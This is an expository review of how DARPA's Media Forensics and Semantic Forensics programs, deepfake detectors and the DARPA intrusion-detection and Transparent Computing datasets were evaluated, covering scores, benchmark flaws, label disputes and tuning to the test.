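The open set grew from about 4,000 images in 2017 to 17,000 in 2018, dipped to 16,000 in 2019 and reached 20,000 in 2020. The number of image journals behind the test images rose from 406 to 2,536. The table gives the best scores from the first two rounds and the last one. The 2017 scores for single images come from the full set of about 10,000, which included the 4,000 that NIST later opened.

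| | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in image detection | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Detecting doctored images (ROC-AUC) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Locating edits in images (MCC) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Detecting doctored videos, without metadata (ROC-AUC) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Detecting a splice between two given images (ROC-AUC) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Matching an image to a camera (ROC-AUC) | not tested | 0.87 | 0.87 |
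| Matching an image to an event (ROC-AUC) | not tested | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The location scores for 2017 and 2020 come from systems that gave answers for 97 and 94 percent of the images, respectively. The other scores cover all images. In 2018, 25 teams took part across all the tasks.

Image detection improved after the first year and then seems to have stalled, but this trend is uncertain because both the software and the test images changed every year, as Lee and colleagues point out in their comparison of 2017 with 2018. The later tests included newer kinds of edit, such as those made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early type of AI image generator, so the detectors may have improved while the test became harder. Testers can separate these effects only by running old software on new images, which requires the teams to have handed over their software.

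Some score changes had more to do with which teams took part. The splice score fell from 0.77 in 2018, when four teams entered the task, to 0.60 in 2020, when only Kitware did. The best camera-matching score stayed at 0.87 while the number of cameras rose from 39 to 106, which is more encouraging than an unchanged score would normally be.

The best image detectors were still far from ready to screen large collections. A 2020 system from Purdue and the Politecnico di Milano had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 and caught 44 percent of doctored images at a 5 percent false positive rate. In the earlier example of a million images with 1,000 forgeries, it would catch about 440 of the forgeries and raise almost 50,000 false alarms.

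The video results show that ROC-AUC can be misleading on its own. The best video system in 2020 scored 0.92, much higher than the best image detector, but at a 5 percent false positive rate it caught only 27 percent of doctored videos. For an analyst who could tolerate few false alarms, the image detector's performance would have been more useful, despite its lower ROC-AUC.

When software could also read the metadata, the best video score rose to 0.99, with 94 percent of fakes caught at the same false positive rate. I suspect much of this improvement came from marks that editing programs had left in the files. Such marks are real evidence, but a careful forger can rewrite them and a website may strip them out. Finding the altered part of a video was much harder. Fiscus and colleagues show one video with an MCC of 0.91, but the best overall score on the 117 videos in that task was 0.003.

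The clearest early progress was in tracing how images are related. In 2017 the best system found 71 percent of an image's relatives within its first 200 results. In 2018 the best system found 90 percent within its first 300, a slightly easier standard. Systems also got better at building family trees that show which images came from which. Similarity to the true tree rose from 0.42 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. The best system in 2018 was much better at finding the right images (a similarity of 0.79) than at working out which had come from which (0.29).

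### What the detectors caught and missed

For the 2020 images, Fiscus and colleagues ranked 24 types of edit by how well the detectors did on images containing them. Changes to exposure and hue were the easiest to detect. Added shadows were the hardest, followed by crops and splices. This order is a problem for a program about deception, because pasting something into a photograph is more likely to be harmful than brightening it.

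Heavily edited images were easier to detect. Detection was best on images with six to eight edits and among the worst on images with one, since a forger who makes a single careful change leaves less evidence.

Software that could detect an edit could not always locate it. Images with areas filled in by a GAN ranked seventh of 24 for detection but last for location. The software could often tell that these images had been edited but not where, possibly because it had detected a different edit in the same image. Lee and colleagues had found a similar difference between teams in 2018, when the best system at detection was not the best at location.

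NIST also tested deliberate concealment. The data group blurred some images, then added a false camera fingerprint to some of them, and also imitated a particular camera model. The detectors did worse with each added layer. This is the closest the test came to an opponent who adapts to the detectors, but the layers were fixed in advance, and nobody studied a particular team's detector to design an edit that would defeat it.

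Some of the high scores may reflect how NIST built the test. The genuine images in these comparisons were originals from known cameras, while many of the doctored ones had also been compressed or put through a simulated upload to Facebook or Instagram. Detectors did better on doctored images saved at low quality than on those saved at high quality, which is odd if they were detecting the forgery itself. They may have been detecting the compression, in which case they would also flag many genuine photographs that had been compressed.

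The 2018 test of GAN detection had a similar flaw. Many of the GAN-edited images also contained ordinary edits such as color changes, so a system could do well without recognizing GAN edits. The best system scored 0.79 on images, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and advise caution in using the results or even the data.

### What the design depended on

The testers had to know whether and how each image had been altered, which was possible because the data group made the forgeries and photographed the originals. Without the journals, NIST could still have scored yes-or-no answers, but it couldn't have scored how well detectors located edits or caught particular types of edit, and those scores showed where the detectors were weak. The method also assumes that forgeries made to order resemble those of real opponents, which even detailed journals can't establish.

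Test cases also had to be easy enough to make in the thousands. Testing every combination of edits was still impractical. Testing 70 types of edit at two settings, with 125 examples of each, takes 17,500 images. But the typical image in 2019 had a sequence of about four edits, and covering every such sequence would take 70⁴ × 2 × 125, or about 6 billion images, which Fiscus and colleagues called "laughably over execution budget".

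The test designers settled for a mixture of manual and automated forgeries. In the main 2018 image test, 30 percent of the journals recorded realistic forgeries that people made by hand, 31 percent were human journals that a program had extended with further edits, and 39 percent were made entirely by another program. Automation kept the cost down, but some teams' detectors did better on human edits and others on automatic ones, so a team's rank depended partly on the mixture.

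Media Forensics cost more than the $4.4 million grant to the Purdue-led team, which covered one group of researchers for four years but not the other detector teams, the data group or NIST. A funder copying the design would have to budget for the testing separately.

Test images become less useful once developers have trained on them, so funders have to keep paying for new ones. After MediFor, NIST continued the tests as the *Open Media Forensics Challenge*, which was open to anyone, offered no funding to participants, and reused the 2019 images. In June 2021 Mayachitra, a company that had taken part in MediFor, scored 0.99 on those images, while the only other team on the leaderboard scored 0.62. Mayachitra's best system on the new 2020 images had scored 0.81. That system's name includes "mfc171819", apparently a reference to training data from the 2017 to 2019 challenges. If the 2021 system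 was trained on similar data, it had probably seen the test images before. Nobody posted a score in the general test of doctored videos, but two teams entered a separate test of deepfake videos, where the best score was 0.82.

Finally, the teams needed a tester they could trust with their software and their failures. NIST had no detector of its own in the competition. The 2017 agreement barred teams from publicly comparing their results with other teams', and the 2018 report identifies teams only by codes such as T07. These protections probably made it easier to enter a weak or experimental system, but outsiders reading the report couldn't tell whose detector had worked.

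## Semantic Forensics and detector performance on real-world media

The detectors in Media Forensics looked for traces of editing in an image or video. They were little use against one of the easiest kinds of deception, a false caption on a genuine photograph, because the photograph itself has not been edited. Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which DARPA ran from 2020 to September 2024, tried to catch this kind of deception as well as synthetic media.

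### From statistical traces to errors of meaning

In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, program manager Turek (2019) presented the plan to prospective teams. He described existing detectors as statistical, narrow or both. One text detector relied on language models' tendency to choose more predictable words than people do. Turek expected forgers to move on to fabricating whole events, with text, audio, images and video generated in bulk. The parts of such a fake have to be consistent with one another, and the generators of 2019 were bad at this.

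SemaFor continued to use statistical detection and added checks of meaning. Turek's design kept a component for finding manipulation within a single image or recording. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023), which DARPA funded, still used frequency patterns to look for generated images. So did some image classifiers that the software company Kitware built for the program, according to Kitware's *DARPA SemaFor*.

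### Detection, attribution and characterization

Turek divided the work into three tasks:

- **Detection** is deciding whether someone has falsified a media item, by reasoning about inconsistencies in its meaning.
- **Attribution** is deciding whether an item really comes from the person or organization it claims to come from.
- **Characterization** is deciding whether someone falsified it with malicious intent, for example to make a story more polarizing and more likely to spread.

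His example was an invented news story, credited to a Bob Smith of "NewsWire", about a "vast, violent group" protesting cuts in Social Security outside the US Capitol on a rainy day. A photograph, a video and an audio clip accompany it. Detection software would extract the claims in the text, identify the people, objects and actions in the picture, and compare the two. The claim that there was a protest passes because the picture fits it, but the claim that the group was violent fails because nothing in the picture supports it. The audio also conflicts with the story, since a speaker thanks a cheering crowd for coming out on a beautiful spring day.

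For attribution, the software would compare the story with Smith's earlier work. Smith normally covers technology, the vocabulary suggests another writer, and NewsWire uses pictures differently. For characterization, it would use the number of inconsistencies, the unsupported word "violent" and the false attribution to a credible source, which together suggest malice.

In this example, the software will report an inconsistency that isn't there if it fails to recognize a burning car in the photograph. Turek therefore asked teams to explain how their software would account for its own recognition errors. A real inconsistency could also come from a careless reporter who wrote "violent" without meaning to deceive anyone. A forger could defeat this check by using a genuine photograph of a violent protest somewhere else.

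### Teams, tests and unseen generators

Kitware, Purdue, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, led the four detection teams. Lockheed Martin led the team that combined their software into a prototype for analysts, and PAR Government Systems ran the tests. Five more teams studied the threat and supplied new kinds of fake media, according to a 2021 DARPA announcement.

SemaFor's conflict-of-interest rules barred the evaluator from building detectors or the combined system, and no institution could win awards to build both. A threat team could do other work if it had a plan for managing the conflict. But SemaFor put one contractor in charge of both making the test media and scoring the results, jobs that Media Forensics had divided between PAR and NIST.

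Turek planned a test every eight months over three phases, with the items growing from single news articles to collections of stories about an event. Detectors were to catch 80 percent of falsified items at a 10 percent false positive rate in the first phase, 85 percent at 8 percent in the second and 90 percent at 5 percent in the third. Turek's baseline for existing image software was already 80 percent at 10 percent, so teams in the first phase had to match that performance on more complicated material. The final target equals the performance of the hypothetical detector described earlier. When 1 image in 1,000 was doctored, more than 98 percent of that detector's alarms were false.

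The program needed an unreleased generator to test detectors on one that was new to them. Luebke, in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation*, describes how NVIDIA, which led one of the threat teams, gave forensic researchers images from its StyleGAN3 generator before publishing the code. The company also gave them 27,000 unreleased images from the collection that had supplied the generator's training data. These were a good control because a detector couldn't succeed just by picking up differences between the kinds of collection that the real and generated images came from.

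One detector identified StyleGAN3 images with up to 95 percent accuracy without having trained on any, and another, from the Politecnico di Milano, had a ROC-AUC of 0.999. NVIDIA selected these results. StyleGAN3 was a GAN, a type of model that forensic researchers had studied for years, so the results don't show that the same detectors would recognize images from diffusion models, a different type that soon became common.

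### Few published scores

Few results from SemaFor's own tests are public. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the program limited its audio evaluations to the teams it funded.

The Berkeley team's *Twitter-COMMs* (Biamby, Luo and colleagues, 2021) is an exception. The team collected 884,331 tweets with images about climate change, COVID-19 and military vehicles, and automatically made false examples by pairing one tweet's text with another tweet's image. In the harder examples, the image came from the tweet with the most similar text. The team then trained a classifier on top of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common form so that software can compare them.

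The program's evaluators had people add inconsistencies by hand to genuine pairs of pictures and captions. The table shows the share of altered pairs that the software caught at a 10 percent false positive rate.

| Test set | False pairs | CLIP without further training | Berkeley's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mismatches of tweets | 13,276 | 74% | 80% |
| Human-made fakes from news | 256 | 29% | 42% |
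| Human-made fakes from Twitter | 122 | 76% | 88% |

The detector did better than the first-phase target on tweets and much worse on news. The team had access to the news set but not the Twitter set, so the high score on tweets can't be a result of tuning to the test. That score is imprecise because the Twitter set had only 114 genuine pairs, and about 11 of them determined where the 10 percent threshold fell. Biamby and colleagues also point out that the human-made fakes only imitated real misinformation.

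### Deepfakes collected from the internet

DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) credits the two media programs with "hundreds of analytics and methods" and with reducing the risk of developing such tools. The number of tools doesn't show how well they work, and a reduction in development risk is hard to check. Outside studies can answer the narrower question of how well detectors from any developer worked on real deepfakes around the time the program ended.

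*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. Most came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit detection service for journalists and later the public. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Seven labelers traced original sources, consulted fact-checkers and looked for signs of AI, discarding anything they couldn't classify.

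Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each medium, along with 22 commercial models. They also retrained the open detectors on 60 percent of the new data and tested them on the rest. The first two columns of scores below are averages calculated from their published results.

| | Open detectors, original test sets (ROC-AUC) | Open detectors, 2024 deepfakes (ROC-AUC) | Best open detector after retraining (ROC-AUC) | Best commercial detector (ROC-AUC) | Best commercial detector (accuracy) |
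|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 82% |

Detectors that had been nearly perfect in the laboratory did little better than guessing on real-world media. Retraining greatly improved detection of fake video and audio, which suggests that much of the problem was old training data. But the retrained detectors were tested on media from the same year as their new training data, so their scores don't show how well they would detect the next year's fakes.

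Detectors would probably score higher on ordinary social media than on this collection, because people usually sent TrueMedia.org items they couldn't judge themselves. The audio results probably overstate the accuracy of commercial detectors, because when sources couldn't settle whether a recording was fake, the labelers called it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

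Poor tuning also made the open image detectors look worse than they were. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose better training settings for one of the simple approaches that Chandra and colleagues had tested. This raised its accuracy from 63 to 81 percent, nearly matching the best commercial product.

Other collections show similar weaknesses. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, detectors from universities and governments did relatively poorly, and all struggled, especially with video. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the best commercial accuracy on the 173 videos was 77 percent, in an article promoting the company that achieved it. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that video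 detectors with a ROC-AUC above 0.9 on some datasets fell to around 0.5 on others. FTCN had the best overall average, 0.80, but had scored 0.50 on the 2024 deepfakes, so a buyer could learn very little from one published score.

These studies don't test SemaFor directly. Chandra and colleagues don't connect any of their detectors with the program, although a commercial product could contain ideas from it. Lin and colleagues' government category isn't the same as SemaFor. The studies show that the problem remained unsolved after the program, but the program may still have helped.

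### Comparison with people

Chandra and colleagues estimate that expert analysts would be at least 90 percent accurate, better than any detector they tested. They did not measure this accuracy directly, but inferred it after a lead labeler rechecked a tenth of the items and found disagreement of 6.6 to 9 percent. Two labelers can agree and both be wrong. The labelers could also search the web for an original video, while the detectors had only the file. An investigator with time to do research would be expected to be more accurate than software under those conditions.

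In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 ordinary people correctly identified 71 percent of fake recordings and 64 percent of real ones, while a machine detector was right 94.5 percent of the time. In 2021, a smaller group had correctly identified 73 percent of each. People had become only slightly worse at spotting fakes but much more inclined to doubt real speech. A detector that often flags real speech as fake could increase that doubt.

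### Hidden tests with new generators

The closest thing to an outside test of SemaFor's own software is the SAFE audio challenge. Entrants submitted programs to be run on recordings they never received. The organizers adjusted the difficulty of the first task until two SemaFor detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of fake and real items that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) The score is a useful reference point, but it isn't an independent measurement, because the organizers chose it.

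The winning team, from the Politecnico di Milano, scored 0.87 on unaltered synthetic speech, only slightly above the SemaFor detectors. Its score fell to 0.80 after compression and similar processing, and to 0.66 on recordings the organizers had disguised, where it caught only 39 percent of fakes. The organizers had used their existing detectors to find the most effective disguises, which included adding car noise and playing the speech through a loudspeaker and recording it again.

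The team reached 0.87 after many attempts. Its first entry scored 0.52, and no team's first entry reached 0.65. Entrants received limited feedback on part of the hidden data and improved over months of resubmitting. An analyst with a suspicious recording gets no such feedback, so the early scores may better indicate how a detector would perform on unfamiliar speech.

A later challenge tested detectors on videos from 13 generators and real videos from 21 sources. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball et al., 2026) reports a best ROC-AUC of 0.93 on unaltered videos and 0.82 after changes such as compression, resizing and added captions. Filming the screen with another camera reduced the top teams' average to 0.62. No detector worked at a false positive rate below 1 percent.

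Several teams did well on generators absent from their training data. One team trained on a single generator and still scored 0.88 overall, which is encouraging for detecting fakes made with future generators. But it scored only 0.62 on two of the generators, and an attacker could choose one of those.

The organizers of the two challenges included researchers at STR, which had led a SemaFor threat team. The challenges' sponsor, the Digital Safety Research Institute, has an agreement with DARPA to continue SemaFor's work. The University of Naples, which won the video challenge, had contributed to Media Forensics, as had the Politecnico di Milano. These ties give some support to DARPA's view that its money built up the field, but they don't show that the winning software came from either program.

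### Detection or provenance

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that each new condition can combine with all the existing ones, so the number of combinations missing from a detector's training data grows faster than anyone can collect data to cover them. The SAFE audio challenge combined 13 speech generators with 18 kinds of processing, for 234 combinations, and a fourteenth generator would have added 18 more. Attackers can look for combinations that nobody has covered, so security depends on a detector's worst performance, but benchmarks usually report the average.

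The main alternative to detection is provenance, a signed record attached to a file that shows its origin and edits. Checking the signature requires no knowledge of the latest generator. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) calls for provenance or watermarking standards because deepfakes may become impossible to detect by eye or ear. According to The Decoder, a Microsoft report explicitly gives detectors a secondary role. Microsoft's team put proprietary detectors at about 95 percent accuracy when nobody was deliberately attacking them, and found free ones below 70 percent. The team also warned that people trust a detector more as it improves, which presumably makes its remaining mistakes more harmful.

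Provenance records also have gaps. Older files don't have them, websites can strip them out, and a forger has no reason to attach an honest one, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery. The signing process also has to be secure, so Microsoft recommends doing it in a protected part of the processor. A genuine photograph with a valid record can still be given a false caption, a problem that SemaFor's checks of meaning were supposed to address.

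Defenders of detection usually intend the tools for something more modest than a final verdict. Turek compared them to spam filters and said technology would not solve the whole problem, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. The tools' scores would help analysts decide what to look at first.

At its chosen threshold, the winning detector in the video challenge caught 84 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 12 percent of real videos. If 1 video in 1,000 is fake, an analyst who checks 1,000 flagged videos will find about 7 fakes, compared with about 1 in 1,000 videos picked at random. On the processed videos, the detector caught 66 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 18 percent of real videos, so the analyst would find about 4. The detector therefore saves effort, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to call a video fake.

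Attribution is the other argument for keeping forensic tools, since the people behind a disinformation campaign won't identify themselves. Kitware says its image analysis was instrumental in exposing the Russian Doppelganger campaign, but gives no figures or details that would let outsiders judge its contribution. Kitware also built detectors for particular people, which compare the face and head movements in a video with those in genuine recordings of the person. These detectors should depend less on which generator the forger used, but they require a collection of recordings for each person, so they suit presidents better than private citizens.

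NIST found that software for distinguishing machine-written summaries from human ones was still reasonably effective and had improved over several rounds of testing, although some generators could fool most of the detectors. It is therefore too early to say that detectors are losing everywhere.

### Conditions for the design

SemaFor looked for errors of meaning, so it depended on generators continuing to make them. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) had already raised the possibility that generators would keep text and images consistent. By 2026, Trapeznikov and colleagues were writing that new video generators increasingly defeat the traditional checks for such errors. The leading entries in their challenge relied instead on large general-purpose vision models, often trained with synthetic copies of real images to learn the traces a generator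 leaves.

Testing on unseen generators required a developer willing to share its work before release. NVIDIA participated in the program and did not want to deceive the detectors. A hostile developer wouldn't cooperate, so this kind of test is a better measure of how detectors handle new technology than of how they handle new opponents.

SemaFor kept most scores private, which worked because the program manager, who decided what to fund, could see them. But outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the program met its final target of 90 percent detection at a 5 percent false positive rate.

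## Shared datasets and what happens after their release

SemaFor kept most of its scores private. Decades earlier, DARPA's speech and language programs had been more open, with many groups working on the same published data. DARPA later tried this approach for detecting computer intruders, with much worse results.

### The common-task method

In the common-task method, an organizer gives every team the same task, training data and metric, and withholds the test answers until the teams submit their results. The teams compete on scores but also share their methods, so others can adopt a good idea before the next round.

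DARPA adopted the method when it returned to speech recognition around 1986, after funding little research on it for roughly a decade. In the first tasks, people read aloud on restricted subjects, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 64,000 words. Charles Wayne, who was managing two DARPA programs in 1991, wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that both emphasized "objective performance evaluation". Some researchers had objected to being tested twice a year.

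*Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, argues that the method reinforced itself. Speech is ambiguous, so recognizing it involves guessing, and frequent scoring rewarded the statistical methods that guessed best. Those methods needed as much training data as possible, which gave everyone a reason to share. Taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without funding. But limited access to data was still holding the field back, which is why the Linguistic Data Consortium started in 1992, according to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

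A young field should benefit most from shared datasets, because newcomers can start work without collecting their own data and can see at once whether an idea beats the existing ones. The evidence that shared datasets help is mostly testimony from participants. Computers also became much faster while speech recognition was improving, so it is hard to know how much of that progress came from sharing datasets.

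### A simulated Air Force base

MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran DARPA's evaluations of intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999, using testers with a background in speech recognition. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues wrote that they wanted the tests to help intrusion detection as earlier tests had helped speech recognition.

The researchers first considered recording a real network, but this would have exposed private messages, and attacking the network could have damaged it. Removing the private information would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web session. So they built an imitation of a small Air Force base and its connection to the internet. Programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and editing documents. A few real machines simulated thousands. Some emails were random text with the same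 word and word-pair frequencies as about 10,000 real messages, and the web pages were copies of popular sites. People did the tasks that were too complicated to automate.

The testers launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against this network. Each type took between a week and a month to prepare. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labeled, followed by two weeks without labels. They ran their own detectors and returned a suspicion score for each connection. Lincoln Laboratory then plotted the share of attacks detected against the number of false alarms per day.

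At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63 to 93 percent of attacks whose types had appeared in training, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new types, including some that gave a remote attacker full control of a machine.

The 1999 evaluation therefore concentrated on new attacks. It also added a Windows machine, attacks from inside the base and two weeks of attack-free training traffic, so that detectors could learn what normal activity looked like. Eight groups took part. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reported that the best systems in each category detected 72 percent of old attacks carried out openly and 19 percent of new ones. No system detected any instance of ten of the 58 attack types.

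### McHugh's critique

In 2000 John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University published a long critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He found no evidence that Lincoln Laboratory had checked whether detectors raised false alarms on its simulated traffic as they would on real traffic. False alarms come from ordinary traffic, so a false alarm rate measured in a simulation is only as accurate as the simulation. The real internet is full of garbled packets and sudden floods caused by badly written software, and these can look like attacks. As far as McHugh could tell, the simulation had left them out.

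The simulated base also carried little network traffic. On four days that McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Lippmann and Haines's team replied, in effect, that the rates matched a small Air Force base at the start of the project. This is a fair defense of the simulation, but the false alarm counts would still not apply to a busier network, because a detector that examines ten times as much similar traffic will raise about ten times as many false alarms per day.

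DARPA had set a goal of a 0.1 percent false alarm rate, and McHugh asked what it was a percentage of. The 1998 test data had about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so the goal would allow about 66 false alarms a day if testers counted sessions and many more if they counted packets. Detectors classify different units, so a single denominator can favor some designs over others.

McHugh also criticized the attack mix as unrealistic, since only 64 of some 300 attacks were probes, by far the most common kind in practice. Nearly half of the test attacks targeted one machine, so a team could have cut its false alarms by ignoring most of the other machines. McHugh added that Lincoln Laboratory seemed to have run no pilot study. Some participants said that a third to a half of their total effort had gone into evaluation work that did them little or no good, while others credited the evaluation with much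 of their progress.

McHugh worked from the public record and mainly showed that Lincoln Laboratory had not justified its simulation, which does not mean the scores were wrong. The critique did not undermine the finding that detectors missed new attacks, because that finding hardly depended on the background traffic. McHugh thought testers could have reached the same finding with much less effort.

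### Catching attacks with one byte

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) supplied the missing evidence. Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector "that could not possibly work". It checked one byte in the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in the training traffic.

The best version of the detector used only the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45 percent, with 43 false alarms in two weeks. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected 40 to 55 percent of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, the detector found no attacks.

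The simulated traffic was far too regular, as their comparison of the two kinds of incoming traffic shows.

| | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Remote addresses opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Values of the packet lifetime counter | 9 | 177 |
| Values of the connection window size | 7 | 523 |
| Names of web browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of the secure login program | 1 | 32 |

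The real sample had about four times as many connections and was three years newer, but this explains only a little of the difference. Most visitors to a real web server come from unfamiliar addresses, while in the simulation almost nobody did except the attackers. Some attack packets also had a lifetime counter one lower than in normal packets, probably because the testers had launched the attacks from a different physical machine.

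Mahoney and Chan proposed repairing the old data by mixing in real traffic. When they tested LERAD, one of their more serious detectors, on the mixed data, its detections fell from 87 to 30. The share with a plausible explanation rose from 56 to 83 percent, by criteria they admitted were somewhat subjective. But the number of plausible detections fell from 49 to 25, so much of the detector's apparent performance had depended on the clean background. Mixing also could not fix any artifacts in the old data's telnet traffic (an old form of remote login), because their server had none to mix in.

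### The long life of KDD Cup 1999

By 2000, more than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 recordings. The organizers of KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining contest, had also turned them into a table of connections for entrants to classify as attacks or normal traffic. The table let machine-learning researchers who knew little about networks work on the problem, as a common task should, but it also meant that people who didn't know the data's faults were using it.

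In 2007 Terry Brugger addressed the researchers using the dataset in a letter to a data-mining newsletter, *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*. Others produced a cleaned version, NSL-KDD, to fix some of the dataset's statistical problems. FKIE-CAD, which publishes a catalog of intrusion datasets, advises using even this version "with reservations, if at all". Cleaning can't add the variety that the underlying simulated data lacked in 1998. Even so, work on protecting Internet-connected devices has treated both versions as leading datasets, and UCI's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1998) still offers the original four million records for download.

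### Transparent Computing

DARPA's Transparent Computing program recorded activity inside each computer rather than traffic between computers. Its software logged events such as a program starting another program, writing a file or contacting an internet address. Researchers join these events into a provenance graph, which shows how one event led to another. An intrusion might appear as a browser writing a file, which then runs as a program and contacts an unfamiliar server.

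In 2018 the program ran a two-week exercise in which red teams attacked machines running five different recording systems, while scripts imitated ordinary users. DARPA released the recordings that year and those from a later exercise in 2019. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) used 28.3 gigabytes of data from one machine in the first exercise and 295.8 gigabytes from three machines in the second.

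Few public datasets were comparable to DARPA's recordings. *Kairos* (2023) used them to test whether software could reconstruct an attack, because DARPA had described what the attackers did, while the exact attack procedure in a rival dataset was unknown. Scores were high from the start. *UNICORN* (2020) reported between 0.98 and 1.0 on every measure for three sets of recordings, although one set included only two graphs of normal activity. *Xanthus* (2020) objected that DARPA had withheld recordings of the harmless activity before the attacks, which detectors need in order to learn what is normal. Researchers now also test language models on the data. The samples that *HIDBench* (2026) took from it contained between 753 and 26,598 harmless events for each malicious one.

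### Disagreement over the labels

DARPA described the attacks in prose but did not mark which recorded events belonged to them, as *ORCHID* (2024) points out. Researchers had to label the events themselves, which required judgment. If an intruder takes over a browser that has been running for days, for example, someone must decide whether everything the browser touched is part of the attack.

For one set of recordings, the developers of a detector called ThreaTrace labeled 12,852 items as malicious, while the developers of another, Orthrus, labeled 46. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) scored the same output of a third detector, MAGIC, against both lists. MAGIC's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 94 percent with the first list and below 0.1 percent with the second.

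The scoring rule mattered just as much. ThreaTrace's developers counted a labeled item as detected if an alarm was within two steps of it in the graph, and they ignored false alarms within two steps of a labeled item. Moon and colleagues rescored ThreaTrace's 994 alarms with and without this rule.

| Labels | Precision, exact matches only | Precision, with credit for neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's | 0.7% | 93.8% |
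| Orthrus's | 0.9% | 3.7% |

Only seven of the alarms were on items that ThreaTrace's own developers had labeled malicious. The neighbor rule counted those alarms as correctly detecting 12,847 items, against 843 false alarms. The rule has some justification, because an alarm close to an attack can still help an investigator, but few readers would guess its effect from a reported precision of 94 percent.

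Researchers are still correcting the labels. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared Orthrus's list with DARPA's reports, found that the list omitted whole documented attacks, and added 21 malicious items across three sets of recordings. It treats the new labels as better supported because several detectors had flagged many of these items. This is slightly circular, since the labels will be used to grade the same detectors. Another project, REAPr, applies one procedure to several datasets. It traces forward from the start of an attack and backward from its final effects, and labels the processes on both paths. It leaves processes reached only by the forward trace out of the scoring, because nobody can be confident what they were doing.

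### Tuning to the test

Once the organizer of a common task publishes the test answers, researchers can try many versions of a detector and report the one that scores best, perhaps without intending to cheat.

Moon and colleagues found that the released code of four detectors used the test labels to choose a version or an alarm threshold. To measure the effect, they trained 40 copies of one detector, Velox, and saved each at seven points during training. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, reflects how many attack campaigns a detector finds and how precisely. Using the test labels to pick the best of each copy's seven versions gave an average of 0.755, compared with 0.423 for taking the last version. Picking the version from the point in training that had worked best for the other 39 copies also gave 0.423. The extra 0.33 therefore came mostly from choices that happened to suit one copy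 on one test, and that luck wouldn't carry over to a new network. Researchers across a whole field can do the same thing more slowly if they keep publishing whichever methods beat the last score on the same recordings.

A common task should at least be hard enough to separate good methods from simple ones. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned detectors with a simple rule that flagged any program whose name or location had not appeared in the training data. The study used the REAPr labels, removed known recording errors and chose thresholds without using the test period. At those thresholds, the rule had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient on all four sets of recordings. On one set, it scored 0.22 and no learned detector scored above 0.02.

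An attacker could evade the list by using programs already on the machine, so it is a check on the benchmark and not a practical defense. Some of the recordings contained little information that more sophisticated software could use. In one set, nearly 225,000 processes shared 130 distinct commands. In the set with the richest descriptions, Guerra and colleagues' own detector scored 0.31, slightly below the list's score, but reached 0.63 with a lower threshold. A user would have to find that threshold without seeing the test results.

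### Remedies and what they require

Releasing a corrected dataset is the cheapest remedy, but both the old and new labels then stay in use. Moon and colleagues propose that researchers state which labels and version they used, count only exact matches, and choose their settings without using the test labels. Guerra and colleagues went further and excluded the 2019 recordings from their comparison because they knew of no public audit of the errors in them.

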